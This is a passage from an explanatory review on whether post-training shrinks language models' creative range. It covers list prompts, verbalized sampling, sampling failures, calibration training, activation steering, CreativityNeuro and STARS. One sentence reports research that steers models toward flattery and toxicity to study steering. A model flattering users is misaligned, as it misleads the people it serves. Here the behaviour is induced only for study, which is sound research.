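If the probabilities matter, adding a request for them to an otherwise unchanged list prompt should help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, although their main subject was a program that chooses the most suitable model for each request. They asked for all the answers a model could think of, either in the user's message or in a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), and tried each version with and without a request for probabilities. The system prompt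 closely followed the wording of the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

They scored the results by diversity coverage. This measure adds up the quality ratings of all the different answers in a set and divides the sum by the highest total possible. The percentages below are for 200 answers to each of the open-ended prompts from *NoveltyBench*:

| Request for all answers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
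|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| In the system prompt | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| The same, with probabilities | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Asking for probabilities lowered the score when the request was in the user's message and raised it by less than one point when it was in the system prompt. For GPT-4o, switching between the two plain list prompts changed the score more than adding probabilities did. Results were also mixed on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America. With 50 answers, asking for probabilities in the system prompt raised Llama's coverage from 72% to 79%, but asking for them in the user's message lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 84%.

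Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all answers, and left it out of their main experiments. Their comparison covers two models and mostly short answers, so it does not overturn the human ratings of story plots. But it makes it hard to believe that asking for probabilities generally restores what post-training removed.

In their main experiments, with 18 open models, asking for all the answers in one list instead of one at a time raised the number of different answers from about 14 to 28 out of 50 for a model chosen at random. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and quality declined further towards the end of each list. On a separate set of prompts, the answers also became about two-thirds shorter. This hardly matters for joke topics or book titles, but it may leave a story little room for a plot.

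Geng and colleagues tested list prompts and verbalized sampling on fiction requests that people had sent to chatbots, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To keep poor writing from inflating the diversity scores, they counted only answers whose quality exceeded 95% of the average for ordinary sampling. They also compared stories by features such as premise, setting, narrator and resolution, so that differences in wording counted for less.

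Under these conditions, a plain list often beat every earlier method Geng and colleagues tried, including verbalized sampling. They note that this contradicts the original results and suggest two reasons. They tuned the number of items per list, and they generated up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies did. The quality threshold may also have contributed, because verbalized sampling lowered the quality of some models' stories in the original experiments, and answers below the threshold do not count toward diversity.

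Geng and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had some reason to want verbalized sampling to look weak. That does not explain why the plain list did so well, since it also competed with their method. Across all the comparisons, asking for several answers has a large and consistent advantage. Asking for probabilities as well adds a smaller benefit that depends on the model, the wording and how researchers handle quality.

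### Thirty different stories, or the same five again

The original diversity scores have a weakness that matters more for judging whether range was lost than for practical use. Zhang and colleagues pooled the 30 answers from six replies and averaged the differences over all 435 possible pairs. If all six replies contained the same five stories, 75 of the pairs would match a story with a copy of itself, but the other 360 would still compare different stories. If all different stories were equally far apart, this set would score 83% as high as a set of 30 different stories. Because the measure barely separates five stories from thirty, a higher score may mean only that the stories within each reply differ from one another.

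Either the Vendi score or a count of different answers would separate the two cases. Liu and colleagues report such counts for five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Asked for all possible answers, these models gave about seven to nine per reply, so it took several replies to collect 50. On average, between 24 and 28 of the 50 were different. There would have been only seven to nine different answers if every reply had repeated the same list, and up to 50 if no replies had overlapped.

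New lists therefore bring new ideas, but about half of the answers repeat an earlier one. These counts rely on the imperfect *NoveltyBench* classifier, and some of the repeats may have occurred within a single list. Even so, models prompted for lists can clearly produce more distinct ideas than one list contains, though fewer than the total number of answers.

Geng and colleagues designed Gacha Decoding to reduce this overlap. The model first names the decisions that will shape a story, such as its setting and main character. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random-number generator picks one. The options for each later decision depend on the choices already made. If the generator picks ancient Rome, for example, the next list might include gladiators or a senate conspiracy, which might never appear in a list of complete story ideas. After the last decision, the model writes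 the story.

With Claude Opus 4.8 on general chat requests, 55 answers from this method covered as much variety as 256 from plain lists. The reported ratios imply that about 12 answers from this method would have matched 256 from verbalized sampling. On a request for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, the method produced several second-person stories, while every other method produced only third-person ones. The random numbers contain no ideas, so all of this material must have come from the model. Asking for a list of whole stories evidently leaves out much of what a model can write.

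This is strong evidence that a tuned model can do more than its default distribution shows. It doesn't establish whether the extra variety is the base model's old range, because none of these studies of lists and Gacha Decoding compares the recovered plots with plots from a base model. The closest evidence is a test by Zhang and colleagues on the Tulu models, in which verbalized sampling brought the diversity of poems back to about two-thirds of the base model's level, but the test compared only diversity scores and not the poems themselves.

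Asking for a list may also add variety, rather than only recover what the base model had. Geng and colleagues found that variety under their method increased as models became more capable, even when variety under ordinary sampling stayed level or fell. If the method only exposed what remained of the base model's distribution, stronger post-training should have left less to expose. Part of the increase may come from better base models, since newer models differ in more than their post-training. But some of it probably comes from models getting better at following instructions, including requests for a different answer, so a list can contain a plot that the base model would almost never have written.

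This uncertainty matters less for an individual plot. If a tuned model writes a good story about a forged will when the prompt doesn't mention wills, it still has both the idea and the ability to carry it out. If the base model wrote such stories too, that part of its range was suppressed rather than lost, and one list is enough to prove it. But even many lists can't show whether the tuned model retains how often the base model chose each plot, because a list includes common and rare plots only once each.

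Answers missing from a model's list are not necessarily lost. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) compared ordinary tuned models with versions in which some layers had been restored to their earlier weights. Both answered the same open-ended factual questions with the same verbalized-sampling prompt, for a total of 128 answers per question. In all three model families, the partly restored models gave more diverse answers and remained highly accurate, so restoring the weights recovered some diversity that the prompt alone had not.

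## Models that can describe a spread of answers but not sample from it

In the test with US states, the probabilities a model wrote down did not match the answers it gave. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this mismatch in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using targets simple enough to score exactly. In a typical prompt, they tell the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They check whether the answers have those proportions over 200 separate calls, and whether the model can write out the proportions in one call.

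### Scoring a model against a target

The score is the total variation distance, or TV. It adds up the gaps between how often each answer should appear and how often it does appear, and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here *P* is the target distribution and *Q* is the observed one. TV is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means they have no answers in common. A model that always answers A scores 0.3 on the 70/30 target. A model that always picks the same number scores 0.8 when the target is an even spread over five numbers, although both models have collapsed to a single answer.

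The main comparison uses five targets: an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, and two uneven spreads over five options. A model that always repeated a single most likely answer would score 0.54 on average. With 200 calls per target, a perfect sampler would still score about 0.03 to 0.06 on each by chance.

### One answer per call

GPT-4o averaged 0.52 when the prompt simply asked for one answer per call, which is close to total collapse. In a related test, the target was 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4 but answered 1 in all 200 calls. When the researchers reversed the 70/30 target to favour B, GPT-4o went from always answering A to always answering B. It evidently uses the percentages, but only to choose a single answer.

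The logits fit this reading. The gap between GPT-4o's top two logits was 6.5 with no percentages in the prompt, and adding the instruction with percentages widened it to 14.75. A 70/30 split needs a gap of about 0.85, and no usable temperature can shrink 14.75 that far.

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that ask for one answer per call. One showed GPT-4o its own lopsided results, another named the bias, and another included 20 examples in the right proportions. Average error across the eight ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Average error was only 0.03, about the same as a perfect sampler's, for each of two prompts that asked for a description of the distribution. One requested a list of 20 answers in the target proportions. The other requested the probabilities, and ordinary software then drew 200 answers from them.

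In one of the eight failed prompts, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer, which for the 70/30 target means A below 0.7 and B above. It applied this rule correctly every time, but its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Direct requests for random values had similar results. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, it switched to 37 about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call. GPT-5.4 varied much more, giving 59 different numbers in 200 calls, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. An even spread would have produced about 87 different numbers, so GPT-5.4 is still biased, but its results show that a tuned model need not collapse as far as GPT-4o did.

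In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the prompt. Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and named the colour whose part contained the number. With this help, Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more passed a statistical test for an even spread over ten digits. They could carry out the procedure for choosing but could not produce the randomness themselves.

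The successful list prompt doesn't produce independent random draws either. GPT-4o's lists of 20 put the answers in nearly the same order every time, so the model seems to have laid out the right proportions instead of drawing 20 times. When the researchers cut the list to one item, the error returned to between 0.30 and 0.60. Keeping only the first item of each list therefore gains nothing, but picking an item at random gets close to the target.

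The prompt states the target distribution, so GPT-4o can describe it almost perfectly by repeating what it has just read, such as that A has a probability of 0.7. The test clearly shows that GPT-4o can't sample answers in those proportions, but it gives little evidence of whether the model knows any proportions that the user hasn't supplied.

### Survey answers

The second half of the study is better evidence on that point. Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents. They prompt the model to answer as an invented person with a given age, income and politics, and repeat this for many such people. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 invented people. The answers were 0.46 from the real ones on average. When they instead asked the model in a single request for the percentage choosing each option,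 its estimates came within 0.22, even though the prompt did not give the percentages.

Matching the invented people to the demographics of each question's actual respondents left the error at 0.48, so the choice of invented people was not the problem. In a smaller test, the researchers asked the same invented person the same question 50 times, and in 57 of 100 cases all 50 answers were identical. Newer models still have a milder form of this weakness. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people's responses vary.

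An error of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the responses are assigned to the wrong answer option. As with the states, GPT-4o's description may rest on general knowledge, since it could have learned the percentages from published reports about these or similar surveys.

A model can also give a consistent description that other models contradict. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a given traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices became stable after a few repetitions. But Llama models of different sizes gave the same top five airports in fewer than 13% of cases, so usually at most one of them could have been right.

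Changing the wording between calls recovered some of the missing spread. When the researchers varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the survey questions, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. They also asked four smaller models open questions, such as a person's occupation or main news source. Using ten paraphrases of each question multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The most likely answer seems to change with the wording, so some of the spread was suppressed rather than lost. Paraphrasing helped much less with the broader prompts in *NoveltyBench*.

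### Where the failure sits

To see what post-training contributed, Jang and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same five targets. Average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5, whose chat version had collapsed completely. They also tested each saved stage of OLMo 2 and found an error of 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before it, so these figures don't show what any stage would have done alone.

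The prompts in these comparisons also differed. The base models saw three worked examples, which they need in order to follow a request, and the tuned models saw none. The next experiment removed this difference by giving every version the same prompt and changing only the weights. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to isolate the update that tuning had made, and then added back a chosen share α of it:

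$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned model as released. An α of 1.25 moves the weights a quarter further in the same direction. The table gives the average error at each setting.

| Update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
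| Qwen2.5, base to chat | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error rises at every step, except at the start for OLMo 2, where it stays flat. The probability of the model's most likely answer rises with it, from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen. Further training that isn't aimed at following instructions doesn't have this effect. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the same base model on trillions more tokens for coding, and its error was 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

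The failure is therefore in the probabilities the model computes, before the software samples from them, and instruction-focused training made it much worse. Gu and colleagues saw the same change when they read off the probabilities for a random digit. With its reasoning mode off, the tuned Qwen3-8B gave one digit a 66% probability and another 31%, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

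Scaling the update shows that the update caused the change, but not that the tuned model still contains the base model's probabilities. Reducing α requires a copy of the base weights, and at α = 0 the result is the base model.

### Training a model to sample what it states

If the probabilities are wrong, further training might correct them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. When a prompt described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. This model's errors often make it too random rather than too narrow.

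They used GRPO, which compares answers within a group. A single score for how well the whole group matches the target would teach the model nothing, because every answer would get the same reward and GRPO subtracts the group's average. Their method instead scores each answer separately:

$$r_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of answer *i*, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other answers in the group that match it. Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 64 contains 58 heads and 6 tails. Each head gets a reward of −0.41 and each tail gets 0.44, so training makes tails more likely. If all 64 answers are heads, the rewards are equal and cancel out. A model as collapsed as GPT-4o was on the 70/30 target would therefore learn nothing from that prompt.

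After 600 training steps, which took about an hour on one GPU, the probability of heads for the unfair coin had dropped to 4%. The researchers measure error as total variation distance minus what a perfect sampler would score by chance. The median error on the training targets, excluding one family of long-tailed distributions, fell from 0.48 to 0.10. On five families that the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.59 to 0.38. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Rewarding variety without a target made sampling worse than no training.

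In a second experiment, the model trained on survey answers and on draws of coloured balls from an urn. Its error also fell by 56 to 69% on prompts that left out the probabilities, where it had to infer them from details such as the balls in the urn.

Verbalized sampling did badly with the untrained model. When asked for five outcomes with probabilities, the model mostly wrote lists that the software could not read. Pooling ten attempts per target removed only 12% of the error, and the readable lists were typically 0.71 from the target. Arabi and colleagues limit this finding to models of 1.5 billion parameters because the original creative-writing gains came from much larger models.

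The result also weakens their claim that the model can state the distributions it fails to sample. Their evidence is that the model could usually name a distribution and give its parameters. But one such prompt described repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551, so the model only had to recognise a geometric distribution and copy the number. When it had to give the probability of each outcome, it was usually wrong. A clear split between describing and sampling seems to require a more capable model.

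### Knowing a range and drawing from it

"Creative range" can mean the different answers a model is able to produce, perhaps with some idea of how common each should be. It can also mean the variety that appears when many people each ask for one answer. In these experiments, post-training can badly damage the second kind of range while leaving much of the first intact.

A novelist who wants ten premises can ask for a list, which only requires the model to describe a range of answers. When a million parents each ask for one bedtime story, the model has to sample from that range, and each parent gets something close to its most likely story. The repeated stories about lighthouse keepers reflect a failure of sampling. They are poor evidence that training erased the base model's other ideas, since the model may still be able to list them.

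Ideas that appear when a model is asked for a list were suppressed, not lost. It is less clear whether the ability to sample from them was lost or suppressed, since none of the eight sampling prompts reliably restored it. A user can work around the problem by letting a random-number generator choose from a list, as Gacha Decoding does for stories. This makes the replies more varied but leaves the model's default just as narrow.

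Some evidence suggests that brief training can widen a model's default range of answers. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 chat models to produce random numbers from mathematical distributions. The shorter version of the training took only 189 steps, and the examples contained no cities, foods or animals. Afterwards, when asked for a random city or food, the models spread most of their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens. Most models also improved on *NoveltyBench*'s combined measure of novelty and quality, though some became worse at arithmetic. Because the training supplied none of the new answers, the wider range seems to have been latent in the models. But the study did not test the models as they were before post-training, so this may not be the variety they had then.

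The evidence linking numerical sampling to story writing is still weak. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 448 sampling problems and compared seven of them on creativity tests, which is too few to settle whether the two abilities are related. Models that sampled more accurately tended to score higher on measures that combine quality and variety, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.78. But sampling accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with the number of different answers (−0.21), and the model that gave the largest number of different answers was the worst sampler of the seven.

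Sampling in requested proportions is also a different task from writing varied stories. A base model writes varied stories because it imitates varied text, not because it follows an instruction about proportions. Base models are mediocre at following such instructions too. All three in the comparison by Jang and colleagues missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more, so part of the failure existed before post-training. The targets in these studies are all either numbers or choices from a known set of options. Nobody can specify the correct probability of every plot, so there is no comparable way to measure how far a model's stories are from the range they should have.

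## Steering a model through its activations and weights

A small change to a model's internal workings might bring back a plot that changes to the prompt and sampling settings do not. The plot would then have been latent rather than lost. Researchers have tried adding numbers to the model's intermediate results while it writes, which is called activation steering, and rescaling some of its weights beforehand.

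### How activation steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update and adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits. Anyone who runs an open model can change the vector between two layers.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, proposed a simple way to choose what to add to a model's activations. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model continued other text. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the difference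 added it wrote a declaration of love.

A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, so later methods average over many pairs. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, give the standard form:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\bigr), \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h(x_i^+)$ is the activation at the chosen layer for an example with the desired property, and $h(x_i^-)$ is the activation for a matching example without it. The software adds λ*v* at each step of generation. Researchers find the layer and the scale λ by trial and error. When Turner and colleagues steered a small model towards weddings at the best layer, over 90% of its texts mentioned them, compared with about 2% without steering.

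Deshpande and colleagues steered two OLMo 2 models towards four faults, including flattery and toxicity. As λ grew, the answers showed more of the fault but became less coherent and less varied. The study measured variety by repeated wording, not repeated ideas, but there is a geometric reason to expect steering to increase both. Suppose the activations of two stories are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the same vector of length 2, perpendicular to both, raises their similarity to 0.8. Most models rescale activations before using them, so a large shared vector shrinks the differences between the stories.

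### Steering stories

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, built a vector for creative writing in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took 500 story ideas from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4o write a dull version of each. In one pair, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo in the original but delivers it without incident in the dull version. While the model answered dull prompts, they added the average difference in layer 8 activations between the original and dull prompts, scaled by a λ of 3. A human annotator and a larger Llama model each picked the steered story as more creative over 70% of the time.

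The paper describes the steered stories as far more diverse, but this judgment comes from reading them, without a measure of diversity. Its own examples suggest a narrower effect. Asked about survivors who follow a Magic Eight Ball, the unsteered model ended by asking the user what the ball might signify, while the steered model wrote a scene. When the researchers asked for a boring story about an ordinary town and steered at four different layers, all four stories were about a Midwestern town called Oakdale. Asking for a boring story makes this a harsh test, but the vector evidently did not change the model's usual choice of town.

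This is partly because the vector is an average. Each unusual story departs from the usual one in its own way, and unrelated departures largely cancel when averaged. With 500 pairs, they shrink to about 4% of their original size. The average keeps what the creative examples have in common, such as something going wrong, so the vector can make every story more eventful without making the stories differ from one another.

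Steering also tends to fail when a property has no consistent direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. Each produced the intended effect on average, but individual results varied widely, and steering often had the opposite effect. It worked better when the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions. Unusualness is therefore likely to be a poor target, because unusual stories need not resemble each other.

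A property such as storminess suits the method better. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a small Llama model continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* indefinitely, using its own output as input. An artist rated the novella's 529 paragraphs from calm to hurricane, and the model had to follow the same rise and fall. The researchers subtracted the average activation for stormy passages from the average for calm ones, and scored the results with a classifier of the model's activations.

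With ordinary steering, the intensity of the new text correlated at 0.80 with the target, compared with 0.36 when the prompt named the wind force. Generating several steered candidates and keeping the closest match raised the correlation to 0.96. That figure is partly circular because the same classifier chose and scored the candidates, but the artist's own ratings of shuffled passages gave a similar result (0.88, against 0.29 for prompting).

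But steering made the prose worse. An AI judge classed 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering, 58% when the software chose among candidates, 50% with no steering and 44% with prompting. Degenerate passages wandered out of the story, kept repeating a word such as "sailors", or began to sound like a chat assistant. Steering can still control tone where prompting does it poorly, at least in a small model. The installation does not test whether steering widens the range of plots.

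### CreativityNeuro

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed a model's weights instead. Their method needs only short contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and no examples of good answers. It runs the model on both kinds of instruction and scores each weight by how heavily the model uses it:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \sum_{b,t} \bigl|x_j^{(b,t)}\bigr|$$

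Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight, and $x_j^{(b,t)}$ is the number it multiplies at token *t* of instruction *b*. In each layer, the method selects the weights with the highest scores on the creative instructions, for example the top 10%, and drops any that also rank in the top 10% on the other instructions. It multiplies the selected weights that remain by 1 + α and leaves all others unchanged. The score identifies weights that are active while the model processes an instruction such as "Surprise me", but whether enlarging them makes answers more original has to be judged from the results.

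The researchers tested six tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They began with the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between the first seven valid words, which they converted to a percentile among 9,297 people.

| Method | Average human percentile |
|---|---|
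| CreativityNeuro | 94.1 |
| Activation steering, built from scored answers | 93.9 |
| Prompting with creative examples | 87.9 |
| Activation steering, built from prompts alone | 87.8 |

The better activation vector came from the difference between the model's own best and worst word lists. A vector built from the same instructions that CreativityNeuro uses did no better than putting creative examples in the prompt. The gap of 0.2 between the top two methods doesn't show that one is better, because the researchers used the test itself to pick the best of at least 96 combinations of settings for each model. This selection may also explain some of the six-point lead over prompting.

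Both methods made the models repeat themselves less. A model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it gave before steering, 18.9% with activation steering and 15.3% with CreativityNeuro. Before steering, "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. The reported rise in entropy implies that the effective number of words grew by about 50% with activation steering and 80% with CreativityNeuro.

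Next, 720 people rated answers to two longer tasks, which asked for unusual uses of everyday objects and for a game-show challenge. Each person rated five ordinary answers and five steered ones without knowing which were which. With CreativityNeuro, the object uses scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise, averaged over the six models. The challenges scored 0.40 higher for originality and 0.24 higher for creativity. Activation steering produced no reliable improvement on either task.

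The researchers conclude that changes to weights transfer to new tasks, unlike changes to activations. They had tuned both methods on the noun test, so CreativityNeuro did transfer. The failure of activation steering is less general than their conclusion suggests, because the vector came from lists of nouns. A vector built from good and bad game-show challenges might have worked, but the study did not include one.

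Activation steering reduced the average similarity of a model's answers by 6.6% on the object uses, compared with 2.4% for CreativityNeuro. On the challenges, CreativityNeuro had the larger effect, reducing similarity by 5.5% compared with 3.0% for activation steering. Activation steering thus made the object uses more varied, yet raters did not find them more original. Originality and variety evidently differ, and a method can improve one without much effect on the other. The reductions are also modest. If the average similarity were 0.80, a 5.5% cut would raise semantic diversity from 0.20 to about 0.24.

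The more original uses were less useful. One steered model's answer was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters placed this more than one standard deviation above their average for originality and 0.42 standard deviations below it for usefulness. Schapiro and colleagues expected this trade-off because originality and usefulness were already negatively correlated (−0.49) in the models' ordinary answers. To see whether steering did more than trade one quality for another, they also combined originality, surprise and usefulness into a single measure. This measure rose by 15%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

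CreativityNeuro also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge and reasoning, by an average of 3.13 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving unchanged any weight that was also important for MMLU questions. This halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points, while the noun scores rose slightly. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning depend on the same weights. Their method of scoring weights may instead be a poor measure of what each weight does, which they don't rule out.

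### Pushing answers apart

The methods so far push every answer in the same direction. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, push parallel answers away from each other. Their method, STARS, writes *N* answers to one prompt at the same time. At every token, it collects the activations from one layer as the columns of a matrix *H* and looks for a matrix *V* of steering vectors, one per answer, that solves

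$$\max_{V}\; \log\det\bigl((H+V)^\top(H+V)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\top V = \alpha I$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the steered activations. It is zero if two of them point in the same direction, so maximizing it spreads the answers out. The constraint makes the steering vectors perpendicular to one another and gives each a length of √α. The method is named after the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices that satisfy this kind of constraint.

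Suppose two answers have identical activations of length 1. Adding the same vector to both keeps their cosine similarity at 1, but adding a different vector of length 1 to each lowers it to 0.5 if the added vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the original activation.

Solving the problem exactly at every token would be far too slow, so STARS approximates the solution. It starts from random vectors perpendicular to all the current activations, takes one step in the direction of *H* with a step size set by a formula, and then adjusts the result to satisfy the constraint again. In the researchers' tests, this came within about 2% of the slow method's result in 3% of the time.

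The STARS experiments used small tuned models on two tasks, neither of which involved stories or poems. In the first, a model wrote 20 tests for a computer program, and the score was the share of the program's lines that the tests exercised. For Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1, STARS raised coverage from 60% to 91%. Part of this gain came from an increase in the share of tests that ran at all, from 12% to 42%, rather than from greater variety. A comparison method that pushed each answer away from the group's average produced a higher share of working tests than STARS (58%) but covered fewer lines (74%), so STARS seems to have made the working tests more varied.

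The other task asked for four short scientific ideas about a keyword, and an AI judge scored how different they were from 0 to 10. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | STARS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 5.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.51 | 5.17 |
| 1.0 | 5.42 | 5.81 |

STARS nearly doubled the score at a temperature of 0.2, but ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 did better, so most of that gain replaces variety that the low temperature had removed. The gain at a temperature of 1, which is more relevant to post-training, is small. In a repeat of the experiment with three random seeds, STARS raised the difference score at that temperature from 5.27 to 5.75 but lowered originality from 6.01 to 5.75.

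Random steering vectors also raised the score. In another run at a temperature of 0.2, the score was 2.61 with ordinary sampling, 3.27 with random vectors and 3.89 with STARS at the same strength. About half of the improvement from STARS therefore came simply from disturbing the model, much as a higher temperature would.

For the keyword "periodic table", ordinary sampling produced four versions of an interactive app. STARS produced one app, a system for predicting reactions, a periodic table of quantum states, and a scheme for matching genetic variations to medical treatments "based on the periodic table's structure". The last idea is different but makes little sense. Stronger steering can ruin the output. When the researchers applied the higher strength directly to the main activation vector of another model, instead of inside its attention component, only about a quarter of the tests were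 valid code, and they covered almost none of the programs.

### Whose range a steered model shows

Steering vectors can add ideas to a model's output as well as bring out ideas the model already has. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers searched for a separate vector for each sentence and got a frozen model to reproduce the sentence almost exactly. Such a vector works like a prompt, so the output would be little evidence of what the model had kept. The creative vector of Olson and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, since its examples were full of plots, and they acknowledge that it reflects the common subject matter of creative writing. "Surprise me" and random perpendicular vectors contain no plots, so ideas that appear under CreativityNeuro or STARS must come from the model.

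But the model may never have produced those ideas before post-training either. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained only on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It would rightly treat eloquent mathematics as improbable, and perhaps no prompt could elicit any, yet steering might activate eloquence and mathematical ability at once. They present this as an advantage of steering, and it is one for someone who wants new kinds of writing. But it makes it harder to use steering to test whether a model has lost range, because the steered output could be something the base model would hardly ever have produced.

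The best direct comparison of steering in base and tuned models concerns analogies. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) studied seven base models and their tuned versions. For each model, Xu subtracted the activations for requests for a technical explanation from those for requests to explain the same thing with an analogy. An AI judge rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for their analogies, fluency and relevance, and Xu combined the ratings.

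In the tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, steering raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the direction matters. Simply asking the model for an analogy gave a higher score of 4.54. The vector worked best at a scale of 1, and at 1.5 or above the whole answer deteriorated. Steering the base version gave no score above 1.36 at any layer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which had already been trained on instruction data, responded much better to steering. The one with 14 billion parameters scored 3.05, close to its tuned version's 3.14.

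Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in every base model and that exposure to instructions makes it usable. The first claim is hard to test, because any two sets of differently worded prompts produce some difference in activations. The Gemma base models also barely follow instructions, so they would score badly however well they represented analogies. Still, the base and tuned directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.66 in the Gemma models, compared with 0.94 or more in Qwen. So a direction that works in a tuned model can be partly a product of post-training, and steering with it may not restore anything from the base model.

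A steering vector that raises originality shows that the model represents something relevant to it. But none of the creativity studies compares steered outputs with a base model's, so they don't establish whether steering restores the range of outputs the model had before preference optimization. The earlier test with mystery openings would also work for steering, as long as the vector came from material unrelated to crime.

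## How much retraining brings the range back

Further training can change a model more thoroughly than activation steering can, so it may bring back plots that no other method recovers. Because it may also teach the model new plots, the test for latent range uses topics that the training examples leave out.

Comparing the gain in variety on those topics with the gain on the topics in the examples puts a number on this:

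$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain on topics absent from the training data}}{\text{gain on topics present in it}}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the range was still latent in the model, while a value near 0 suggests that retraining taught it anew. Even a value of 1 isn't conclusive, because the model might have just learned a general habit of avoiding its usual answer.

### A narrow default and a lost ability

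Dierking and colleagues made models narrow on purpose, so they knew what a repair would have to restore. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any, from steerability loss, in which the model fails to take another perspective even when the prompt asks for it. A model that suggests meat dishes by default but gives a good vegan recipe on request shows default collapse without steerability loss.

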